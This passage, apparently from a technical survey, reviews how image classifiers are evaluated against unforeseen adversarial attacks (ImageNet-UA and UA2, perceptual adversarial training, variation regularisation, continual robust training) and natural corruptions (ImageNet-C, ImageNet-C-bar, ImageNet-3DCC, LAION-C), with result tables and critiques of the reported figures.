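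For an ordinary l_p attack, A(x, δ) is simply x + δ, and the budget limits the pixel changes directly. For the Snow attack, δ holds the brightness of the snowflakes. A is differentiable, meaning that the attacker can compute how a small change in δ would change each pixel. The attacker can therefore run PGD on δ to look for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon} L\big(f(A(x,\delta)),\,y\big).$$

Snow works as follows:

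1. Create a grid that is zero almost everywhere, with nonzero values at a few scattered positions. These values are δ.
2. Pass a filter over the grid, which turns each nonzero value into a snowflake. A larger value makes a brighter flake.
3. Lay the snowflakes over the photograph and run the network on the result.
4. Compute how the loss changes with each value in δ, by following the gradient back through the network, the overlay and the filter.
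5. Move the values in the direction that raises the loss, and shrink them if their l_2 size exceeds the budget. Then return to step 2, for 100 rounds.

Kaufmann and colleagues chose eight core attacks for their diversity and for how well they work on models of different sizes:

| Attack | What the attacker adjusts |
|---|---|
| Snow | The brightness of individual snowflakes |
| Wood | The shape of concentric rings, like wood grain, laid over the image |
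| Glitch | How far the colours shift within horizontal bars of a greyed image |
| JPEG | The frequency values that JPEG compression stores for each small patch |
| Gabor | The values that generate a striped noise pattern |
| Kaleidoscope | The colours of polygons laid over the image, and the brightness of their borders |
| Pixel | How strongly each block of the image blurs into a single colour |
| Elastic | How far, and in which direction, each part of the image moves |

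Each attack has a low, a medium and a high budget. For Snow these are 10, 15 and 25 in l_2, and for Wood they are 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1 in l_∞. Budgets are not comparable between attacks, because δ stands for something different in each.

### UA2 and the 2023 results

Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy, or UA2, is a model's average accuracy over the set **A** of eight core attacks:

$$\mathrm{UA2}=\frac{1}{|\mathbf{A}|}\sum_{A\in\mathbf{A}}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_A,f).$$

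It replaced the 2019 version's UAR and mUAR scores, which compared each model with adversarially trained reference models. There is one UA2 score for each distortion level, and "UA2" alone means the medium level. These are some of the scores that Kaufmann and colleagues reported in 2023:

| Model | Clean | l_∞ PGD, 4/255 | UA2 | Lowest score on a core attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 (Kaleidoscope) |
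| ResNet-50, trained on l_∞ (8/255) | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 (Kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, trained on l_2 (5) | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 (Kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 (JPEG) |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained on l_∞ (4/255) | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 2.5 (Kaleidoscope) |
| ViT-base, trained on l_∞ (4/255) | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 8.1 (Kaleidoscope) |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 (Snow) |

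ConvNeXt-V2-large and DINOv2 were pretrained on large image collections without labels and had no adversarial training, but both scored higher on UA2 than the adversarially trained ResNet-50s. ConvNeXt-V2-large did so even though l_∞ attacks made it misclassify every image, so a model can do well on this benchmark without l_∞ robustness.

UA2 averages accuracy over attacks, so it is a poor measure of robustness to an attacker who can choose among them. ConvNeXt-V2-large has a union accuracy of zero because the JPEG attack alone makes it misclassify every image. The models also have different weaknesses. ConvNeXt-base with l_∞ training scored 39.0% under JPEG and 2.5% under Kaleidoscope, while ConvNeXt-V2-large scored 0.0% and 16.1%.

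Kaufmann and colleagues recommend l_2 training as a stronger baseline than l_∞ training because the l_2-trained ResNet-50 averaged 13.9% over eight attacks, while the l_∞-trained one averaged 10.0%. The whole gap comes from the JPEG attack, under which the l_2-trained model scored 39.7% and the l_∞-trained model 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the l_2-trained model averaged 10.2% and the l_∞-trained model 10.4%.

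The paper gives DINOv2's l_∞ score as 27.7% in one table and 15.3% in another. The appendix confirms 15.3% for the benchmark's 50-step PGD. The 27.7% is the average of the model's eight core scores and was probably entered in the wrong column. But even 15.3% greatly overstates the model's robustness. When Kaufmann and colleagues used two of the attacks from AutoAttack instead, accuracy fell to 0.0%, even with the budget halved to 2/255. At 4/255, the same change of attack lowered the l_∞-trained ResNet-50's accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8%.

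This makes DINOv2's UA2 score doubtful as well, because the core attacks also use PGD with a fixed step size. A stronger search over δ might find many more errors, so UA2 may overstate robustness much more for some models than for others.

All these scores assume white-box access. An attacker who has to optimise the distortions on a different network does much less damage. In a test on 1,000 images, a small ConvNeXt-V2 model had an accuracy of 82.1% on clean images and averaged 74.7% under core attacks with random settings. Its average was 67.7% when the attacker optimised the distortions on a ResNet-50, and 12.2% when the attacker optimised them on the model itself.

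### What raised the scores

Some of the improvement came from general progress in computer vision. ConvNeXt-V2 added pretraining without labels and a new normalisation layer to the original ConvNeXt design. In models with about 198 million parameters, these changes raised UA2 from 10.6% to 19.1% and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 85.8%. Adversarial training, by contrast, lowered the clean accuracy of the ResNet-50s by about 20 points.

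Kaufmann and colleagues tested more specialised methods on CIFAR-10, with a matching version of the benchmark:

| Training | Clean | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8 | 7.4 |
| PixMix | 95.1 | 15.0 |
| l_∞, 8/255 | 84.3 | 41.4 |
| l_∞, 8/255, with PixMix | 87.1 | 47.4 |
| l_2, 1 | 82.3 | 45.8 |
| Several norms (Meta Noise Generator) | 88.9 | 51.1 |
| l_∞, 4/255, with synthetic images | 92.4 | 51.5 |

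PixMix is a data augmentation method that blends training photographs with intricate pictures such as fractals. Combined with l_∞ training, it improved both clean accuracy and UA2. The gain was larger at a training budget of 4/255, where UA2 rose from 37.3% to 45.1%.

The Meta Noise Generator learns which perturbations to train on to make a model robust to several l_p norms. The paper's main text reports that it raised UA2 to 51.1%, from 21.4% for "the best" l_p baseline. That baseline is an l_2-trained model, but the same appendix table lists an l_∞-trained model at 39.8%, and the main text lists an l_2-trained model at 45.8%. Compared with the 45.8% model, the gain is about five points. The stated l_2 training budget of 2 for the 21.4% model may also be wrong, because the model's clean accuracy is 95.5%, almost the same as with ordinary training.

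Multi-norm training therefore seems to help against unseen attacks, but single-norm training on a much larger set of synthetic images did equally well.

### Training on everything that looks the same

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to replace the list of separate attacks with one perturbation set containing every change too small for a person to notice. Nobody can compute this set exactly, so they approximated it with LPIPS, a distance based on the internal features of a neural network.

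To compute the LPIPS distance between two images, an evaluator runs both through a network such as AlexNet and records the output of every layer. At each position in a layer, the evaluator rescales the features to length 1. Dividing by the square root of the number of positions then keeps large layers from dominating. If φ(x) is the list of all the resulting numbers, the distance is

$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2.$$

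Searching within an LPIPS budget is harder than searching an l_p ball, because the network makes the shape of the set irregular. Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks for it. Perceptual PGD approximates φ as linear around the current image, takes the best step under that approximation, and moves back inside the budget if it has left it. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) instead subtracts a penalty for exceeding the budget:

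$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\; L(f(\tilde{x}),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;\|\phi(\tilde{x})-\phi(x)\|_2-\epsilon\big).$$

The penalty is zero inside the budget and grows steadily outside it. The attack adjusts λ until it finds an adversarial image within the budget. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses a faster version of LPA to make its training images.

To test whether LPIPS matches human vision, Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 judgements of 2,800 image pairs. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then the other image, and said whether the two were the same. For each attack and budget, the researchers compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of pairs that people called different. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS was computed with AlexNet. The study included images from the two perceptual attacks, which optimise against the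 distance and so could have exploited its flaws. The images came from attacks on classifiers hardened against them, which makes the test demanding because Fazlija and colleagues suggest that attackers may have to make more obvious changes to fool a robust network.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the trained models on l_∞, l_2, StAdv and ReColorAdv, which recolours the image, and added JPEG attacks for ImageNet-100. Later papers reuse much of this suite. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, with budgets of 8/255 for l_∞ and 1 for l_2:

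| Training | Clean | l_∞ | l_2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union of the four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞ only | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| l_2 only | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| All four attacks, MAX | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| PAT | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

PAT had higher union accuracy than training on all four attacks directly and took a quarter of the time, but its clean accuracy was 12 points lower. On ImageNet-100, the best version of PAT reached 32.5% accuracy against the union of five attacks, compared with 12.3% for l_2 training.

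It is debatable whether these attacks were really unseen. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) argue in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* that the LPIPS perturbation set already contains a large part of the other attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues' own results support this, since LPA also fooled the model on nearly all the images that were vulnerable to l_2 or StAdv attacks. PAT is perhaps best understood as training on a broader set of perturbations, which covers many attacks without the developer having to specify them.

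A visible patch on a road sign falls outside the set, as do many of the ImageNet-UA distortions. On a 100-class version of ImageNet-UA, Kaufmann and colleagues measured a UA2 of 26.2% for PAT. In the main text, they compare this with 22.6% for the best l_p-trained model, but their appendix lists an l_2-trained model at 25.0%. PAT's lead against these more visible attacks was therefore only about one percentage point.

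### When robustness carries over to a new attack

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal worked out a condition under which training on one attack protects against a stronger one. Let S be the perturbation set used in training, the source, and let T be a larger set that contains S, the target. Split the network into a feature extractor h and a final classifier g. The variation of h over a set N is the furthest apart that two permitted versions of an image can end up in feature space, averaged over images:

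$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{u,v\,\in\,N(x)}\big\|h(u)-h(v)\big\|_2\Big].$$

Suppose that moving the features by one unit changes the classifier's output by at most σ, and that moving the output by one unit changes the loss by at most ρ. The extra loss under the target attack is then

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\le\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T).$$

The proof uses the fact that the worst image in S and the worst image in T both belong to T, so on average their features are at most V(h, T) apart. The classifier and the loss together can multiply this distance by at most ρσ.

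The developer doesn't know T and so cannot measure V(h, T), but can measure the variation over S. To connect the two, Dai and colleagues use an expansion function s, which must be increasing, approach zero at zero, and satisfy

$$V(h,T)\le s\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

for every feature extractor the developer might end up with. If such a function exists, making the features more stable under the known attack lowers the bound for the unknown one.

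A bound on V(h, T) in terms of V(h, S) doesn't always exist. With ordinary training, S contains only the original image, so V(h, S) is zero for every network and gives no information about T. For linear features h(x) = Wx and l_p attacks, the bound exists if W's largest stretch is at most B times its smallest. In that case, if the features barely move under small l_∞ changes, W doesn't stretch any direction much, so l_2 changes can't move them far either.

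Dai and colleagues measured the expansion function on 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 models for each of two source attacks, but did not prove that one exists for neural networks. In all four comparisons, a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the target variation. The comparisons covered only l_2 and l_∞ attacks, so they don't show that the same holds for warping or snow.

The theory led to a training method, variation regularisation, which adds λ times the source variation to the usual adversarial loss. In these CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, the last two columns allow the attacker to use the source attack as well:

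| Source attack | λ | Clean | Source | StAdv | Union of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_2, 0.5 | 0 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| l_2, 0.5 | 1 | 85.2 | 67.4 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
| l_∞, 8/255 | 0 | 82.8 | 47.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| l_∞, 8/255 | 0.5 | 72.9 | 48.8 | 18.6 | 12.6 |

The union includes l_∞ changes of up to 12/255, l_2 changes of up to 1, StAdv and ReColorAdv. Variation regularisation raised the l_2-trained model's StAdv accuracy by more than 33 points without any StAdv images in training. It lowered clean accuracy by about three points for that model and by ten points for the l_∞-trained model. The conflict that *TaFD* describes between l_p and warping attacks is therefore at least partly avoidable.

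Adding the same penalty to PAT raised accuracy under LPA from 9.8% to 30.8%. Union accuracy over the original four attacks barely changed, from 27.8% to 28.8%. Kaufmann and colleagues found that the combination also improved UA2 on the 100-class benchmark, from 26.2% to 29.5%, but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 69.4%.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be quite loose and may predict the actual loss poorly. The bound explains why stable features should help, but an evaluator cannot use it to certify a model against an unspecified attack.

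### Updating a model as attacks appear

A developer can also wait for new attacks and repair the model after each one. In 2025, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues studied continual robust training, in which the developer first trains the model on known attacks, then fine-tunes it each time a new one appears.

Plain fine-tuning on a new attack reduces a model's robustness to earlier ones. Fine-tuning an l_2-robust CIFAR-10 model on StAdv alone reduced its accuracy against l_2 attacks from 69.7% to 45.5%. Fine-tuning it next on l_∞ attacks alone reduced its StAdv accuracy from 54.5% to 11.2%.

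Their remedy is a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's output scores from those for the clean image. Let r_1 and r_2 be the average of this maximum distance for two attacks. If M is the most that the loss can change per unit of output, then with high probability

$$L_1(h)-L_2(h)\le M(r_1+r_2)+D,$$

where D is a correction for the limited number of images. The reasoning is similar to that in the 2022 paper, but neither perturbation set has to contain the other. The penalty reduces the distance for the attack used in training. It cannot directly reduce the distance for an attack the developer has never seen, so any benefit there has to show up in experiments.

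With the penalty, l_2 accuracy fell by 7.6 points after fine-tuning on StAdv, compared with 24.3 without it. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues also replayed old attacks using a method from Croce and Hein, which picks one attack for each batch of images and favours attacks with the highest recent error. The table compares the penalty and replay with MAX updates, which have no penalty and run every known attack on every image. "Known" is union accuracy over the attacks the developer knows about at that stage, and "all" is union accuracy over all four.

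| Newest attack | MAX: known / all | MAX: hours | Penalty and replay: known / all | Penalty and replay: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_2 (initial training) | 69.7 / 1.2 | 8.7 | 69.8 / 31.3 | 17.2 |
| StAdv | 51.3 / 12.4 | 4.0 | 55.8 / 15.3 | 3.5 |
| l_∞ | 35.2 / 34.8 | 5.6 | 35.7 / 35.5 | 2.9 |
| ReColorAdv | 36.0 / 36.0 | 8.5 | 34.9 / 34.9 | 3.4 |

The penalty helped most before any update. A model trained only on l_2 attacks had a union accuracy of 31.3% over all four attacks with the penalty, compared with 1.2% without it. After the last update, MAX had a slightly higher union accuracy than the penalty with replay, and both methods had taken about 27 hours in total. The later updates are faster with the penalty and replay, which shortens the time an attacker has to exploit a new attack. The final model trained this way also had a higher clean accuracy, 87.6% compared with 83.6% for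 MAX.

An update can also make a model weaker against attacks that are still unknown. After fine-tuning on StAdv, the accuracy of the model with the penalty and replay fell from 31.3% to 15.3% over all four attacks, because its l_∞ accuracy dropped from 34.0% to 15.4%. A developer who tested only on known attacks would have missed this. The evaluator should therefore keep some attacks out of every update and test the model against them after each one.

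Retraining from scratch on all four attacks with MAX gave a union accuracy of 37.4% and took 61 hours. In their conference slides, Dai and colleagues say each update is more than three times as fast as retraining. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, retraining gave better results than updating.

Other researchers have run into the same forgetting problem. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) describes it as an obstacle to lasting robustness and combines several specialised networks to reduce it. *SHIELD* (2025) criticises defences that adapt while classifying for dealing with new attacks but neglecting earlier ones.

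### Attacks that nobody has thought of

Every benchmark of unseen attacks contains only attacks that somebody has already invented. *Position*, a 2025 paper on certified robustness (not the 2024 *Position* paper on updating defences), makes the broader case against relying on such lists. It argues that defences respond to specific attacks and usually give little protection against others. Attackers then find new methods, and they need only one that the developer has not defended against.

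Kang and colleagues conceded in 2019 that their suite gives no exhaustive guarantee "over all conceivable attacks". They argued that a varied set of held-out distortions still tests whether robustness generalises, just as varied test sets do in other areas of machine learning. This is a good argument for trusting low scores, because if a model trained on l_∞ attacks fails under most of eight different distortions, it clearly isn't robust to unseen attacks in general.

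High scores are harder to interpret because the core attacks are not a random sample. One research team designed or adapted them all, and chose only fast, differentiable distortions that work on any photograph. Even if they were a random sample, eight attacks would give an imprecise average. DINOv2's eight scores range from 14.2% to 46.2%, which would give its UA2 a standard error of nearly five points. Kaufmann and colleagues reran the benchmark on two ResNet-50s with different random starts and found a standard deviation of 0.1 points or less. That measures how repeatable the test is, but not how much the score would change with eight other attacks.

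Adding more attacks makes the test harder to pass. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models on a single attack and tested them on 12, including the eight core attacks. Their best model, trained on l_∞ attacks with a penalty based on random noise, averaged 51.6% accuracy but had a union accuracy of only 8.4%, which is an upper bound on its robustness to a wider range of attacks.

Many papers still test much less than this. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), a purification defence, reports CIFAR-10 accuracies of 65.11% under l_1 attacks and 73.57% under l_2 attacks, and describes both as unseen threats. These results are evidence of robustness to other norms, but not to warping, recolouring or snow. *Provable Adversarial Detection* varies the network as well as the attack. Its detector was 93.5% to 97.5% accurate on four attacks that were not in its training data, and 87% to 95% accurate in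 a test on attacked images made for a different network.

A perceptual perturbation set partly addresses the objection, because it includes attacks that nobody has named, as long as people would not notice the change. It is also a much harder test. Laidlaw and colleagues' most robust ImageNet-100 model had 2.4% accuracy against LPA, compared with 32.5% against the union of five named attacks. The set excludes attacks that people would notice, so an evaluator still has to test those one by one.

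With fast updating, new attacks will succeed for a while, and the developer tries to keep that time short. This suits an ad blocker, one of Kang and colleagues' examples, because users soon notice the advertisements it misses and each miss does little harm. It is much less suitable for tools that screen for biological threats, which Kaufmann and colleagues give as another use for robust classifiers. A single successful attack on such a tool could be catastrophic, and the developer may not find out about it in time to train on it.

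## Measuring robustness to natural corruptions

Measuring robustness to natural corruptions does not require an attack, because the corruptions caused by weather or cheap sensors are not chosen to exploit a model's weak points. An evaluator degrades the test images, runs the model once on each and averages the results. The hard parts are choosing the corruptions, setting their strength and finding out whether the model's training data included them.

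### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. This gives 3.75 million test images. CIFAR-10-C does the same for the CIFAR-10 test set. The corruptions fall into four groups, and each group has one extra corruption that developers may use for tuning:

| Group | Test corruptions | Extra corruption for tuning |
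|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Developers may train on any data except the test corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on those corruptions and ask anyone who does to say so.

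The downloadable ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. Mintun and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory instead, and warned that this can change the scores, especially for fine-grained noise. Two papers that both report ImageNet-C results can therefore give different errors for the same model.

### Corruption error and its relative version

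Let E_{s,c}^f be the share of images that model f mislabels under corruption c at severity s. Its corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

A model can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on any image. The relative version therefore subtracts each model's error on clean images and compares only the increases:

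$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^f-E_{\text{clean}}^f\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}.$$

(The paper prints this formula without the inner brackets, but its published figures come out only with them.)

ResNet-50 does better than AlexNet on one measure and worse on the other. These are the figures for Gaussian noise, with ResNet-50's noisy error worked out from its published corruption error:

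| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images | 43.5% | 23.9% |
| Average error under Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Increase | 45.1 points | 47.0 points |

ResNet-50's corruption error is 70.9/88.6, or 80%, and its relative corruption error is 47.0/45.1, or 104%. It classifies more noisy images correctly than AlexNet but loses slightly more accuracy to noise. Over all 15 corruptions, its mCE is 76.7 and its relative mCE is 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that ResNet-50 improved on AlexNet mostly in accuracy, and that robustness to corruption in itself had barely changed.

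The two measures sometimes agree. DenseNet-121 has a higher error rate on clean images (25.6%) than ResNet-50, but its mCE (73.4) and relative mCE (92.8) are both lower.

mCE is the better metric for choosing a delivery robot's model because it tracks the total number of errors. Relative mCE shows whether a new design resists corruption better than its clean accuracy would predict, but it is misleading on its own. A classifier that guesses at random among the 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time with or without fog, so its relative mCE is zero, which looks perfect, while its mCE is about 129.

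An mCE is also easy to mistake for an error rate. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 corresponds to an average error of about 61%, or an accuracy of 39%. Croce and colleagues avoid this confusion in RobustBench's corruption leaderboards by using plain accuracy, averaged over corruption types and severities.

### Equal severity is not equal difficulty

Severity 3 is the middle of the scale for both fog and brightness, but the two scales are not calibrated against each other. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet's error is 56.5% for brightness and 92.3% for impulse noise. The mean corruption error (mCE) divides a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's, which is meant to correct for such differences. As a result, one percentage point of error on brightness changes the mCE 1.6 times as much as one point on impulse noise.

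The correction works only to the extent that the corruptions that are hard for AlexNet are also hard for other networks. SqueezeNet, a small network with almost the same clean error as AlexNet, has a corruption error of 97 for fog and 134 for JPEG compression.

Some later benchmarks set severity so that different corruptions change the image by a similar amount, using a measure such as SSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small regions in two images. This does not make the corruptions equally difficult either. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) used SSIM and a pixel-difference measure to calibrate ten corruptions, and tested models that classify an image by first scoring it on a list of named concepts. At the highest severity, one model's accuracy fell from 70% on clean images to 47% when patches of the image were missing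 and to 5% under Gaussian noise.

Averaging over severities can also hide a change in which model is better. For *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (2023), Li, Hong and colleagues trained small networks on clean and very slightly noisy MNIST digits, then tested them on ten levels of noise. They selected the models that did best at level 4 for each training method. These are the accuracies for two of the methods:

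| Training method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |

CAD is slightly ahead at level 4 and more than ten points behind at level 6. The digits are a toy problem, but a similar pattern appeared on CIFAR-10 photographs altered to look poorly lit. A developer who has tested only in light fog therefore has little basis for a claim about thick fog. Evaluators can publish the accuracy at each severity without further testing, since they have already measured it.

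### Training on one noise and testing on another

A corruption's name alone does not determine whether it is unseen. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on distorted photographs in 16 broad classes, such as dog and car. Each network was trained on one kind of distortion, and on that distortion it outperformed human observers, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second.

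Robustness to one kind of corruption barely carried over to another, even between two kinds of noise that look similar to people. Salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white, and uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount. A network trained on either one scored close to chance (6.25%) on the other.

Adding more distortions to the training data did not solve this. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks, each on every distortion except one of the two noises. Each network was accurate on the eight kinds of image it had seen, but only 11% to 14% accurate on the noise left out. A network trained on that noise reached over 70%, so the noisy images were still recognizable.

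An augmentation can also resemble a corruption that a person would not expect it to. For example, adding noise to square patches of an image is close to frosted-glass blur by the feature distance that Mintun and colleagues used to compare augmentations with corruptions. This is probably because the simulated glass shuffles neighbouring pixels.

### ImageNet-C-bar

Mintun and colleagues used the same feature space to build ImageNet-C-bar, a benchmark unlike ImageNet-C. They wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and obscuring patterns, and assembled many candidate sets on which an ordinarily trained network had about the same average error as on ImageNet-C. They then chose the ten corruptions that added most to a set's distance from ImageNet-C. They fixed this procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed.

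The table gives the average error of ResNet-50 networks on both benchmarks. The last two columns are the improvement over ordinary training, in points:

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on C | Gain on C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
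| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image, and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, perform equally well on ImageNet-C. But on the new corruptions, AugMix keeps more than half of its gain, while Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of it.

ImageNet-C-bar is not simply harder than ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation, and three of them made fewer errors on ImageNet-C-bar. The other two did worse on it by about a point or less.

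Ten corruptions are still very few. Two of them, a kind of noise and a checkerboard pattern, account for much of the remaining gains. Without those two, AutoAugment's error is 57.3% and Patch Gaussian's is 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training. Mintun and colleagues suggest treating corruptions like data, with separate sets for training, tuning and testing that do not resemble one another. The four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C don't meet this standard because they look much like the test corruptions. For example, developers are allowed to tune on speckle noise, but doing so partly tunes the model to Gaussian noise, which is one of the test corruptions.

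### Fog with depth

ImageNet-C treats a photograph as a flat sheet, so its blur and fog take no account of how far away things are. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, used the distance to each point in the scene. Their fog follows a standard optical model:

$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,\big(1-t(x)\big),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}.$$

R(x) is the clean pixel, A the colour of the light scattered by the fog, d(x) the distance and β the thickness of the fog. With β at 0.1 per metre, a dog five metres away keeps 61% of its light and a house 30 metres away keeps 5%. The motion blur also depends on distance, blurring near objects more than far ones, and the focus blur leaves one part of the scene sharp.

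The full set has 20 corruptions. ImageNet images come without distances, so ImageNet-3DCC uses estimates from a depth-prediction network. In a test on indoor scenes with known distances, a model's errors on images made with estimated depth had a correlation of 0.79 with its errors on images made with true depth. To check realism, a similar test compared the focus blur with blur from a commercial effects program, and a model's errors on the two had a correlation of 0.80. This is reasonable evidence that the focus blur is realistic, but it doesn't test the other corruptions. Where a corruption has a counterpart in the older benchmark, each severity is set to give the same average SSIM as the counterpart.

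Model rankings on ImageNet-3DCC broadly follow those on ImageNet-C, but some methods' advantages shrink. ANT, a training method based on learned noise, beats AugMix on ImageNet-C but only matches it on ImageNet-3DCC. Adding DeepAugment to AugMix also helps much less there. ImageNet-3DCC is best for testing whether a gain holds on more realistic versions of familiar corruptions. ImageNet-C-bar is a better test of unfamiliar corruptions, although some of them, such as checkerboards, are unlikely to occur in practice.

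### LAION-C and models trained on the web

All these benchmarks rely on developers knowing roughly what is in their training data. That was realistic in 2019, because most models trained on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs. Many current models train on lightly filtered web collections such as LAION, which holds hundreds of millions of images or more. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and heavily compressed images. They argue that a high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect exposure to the test corruptions during training rather than an ability to handle new ones.

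Their answer was to design six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web:

| Distortion | What happens to the image | Mildest level | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Other pictures of similar colour replace small tiles | 4-pixel tiles | 28-pixel tiles |
| Glitched | Random regions slide sideways and the colours separate | 4 regions | 20 regions |
| Vertical Lines | Short coloured strokes redraw the image | 224 columns | 60 columns |
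| Geometric Shapes | Overlapping squares, circles and stars cover it | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Small patches of other photographs cover it | 100 patches | 1,200 patches |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Alternate cells of a grid become lighter and darker | Shifts of 50 | Shifts of 150 to 255 |

The test images come from ImageNet's validation set and are grouped into 16 broad classes of 273 images each. Each image is distorted in six ways, at five levels each, for a total of about 131,000 distorted images. Li and colleagues set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would do no better than chance.

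To check that LAION-C's distortions are further from the LAION web data than ImageNet-C's are, the LAION-C paper compares collections of images using FID, a distance based on the average and spread of their features in a network. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. The paper also reports that models score much lower on LAION-C. Neither result shows whether the distortions are unfamiliar or just strong, since covering most of an image with shapes would increase the distance and lower the scores even if such images were common online. The better argument is that few people post photographs chopped into coloured vertical strokes.

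Some of the distortions are new to the training data but not entirely new to researchers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Glitched and Geometric Shapes resemble Glitch and Kaleidoscope from ImageNet-UA, although an attacker optimises the ImageNet-UA versions.

Low scores on LAION-C would be weak evidence of poor robustness if the distortions had erased the objects. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a large vision transformer on training images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers, so the distorted images still contain much of the information needed to recognize the objects. The researchers did this only to find out what accuracy was possible, and they ask developers not to train on LAION-C.

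### People against models

Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory, with a cash bonus for high scores. Each person saw 600 images, 300 for each of two distortions, with two and a half seconds to look and two more to choose a class. These are the average accuracies over the five levels:

| Distortion | EVA-G | EVA02-L | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 | Best human | Average human |
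|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 28.0 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical Lines | 53.6 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 18.8 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | 70.8 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 20.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 97.2 | 93.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 23.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric Shapes | 81.0 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 21.2 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 7.0 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
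| All six | 67.5 | 66.8 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 19.9 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

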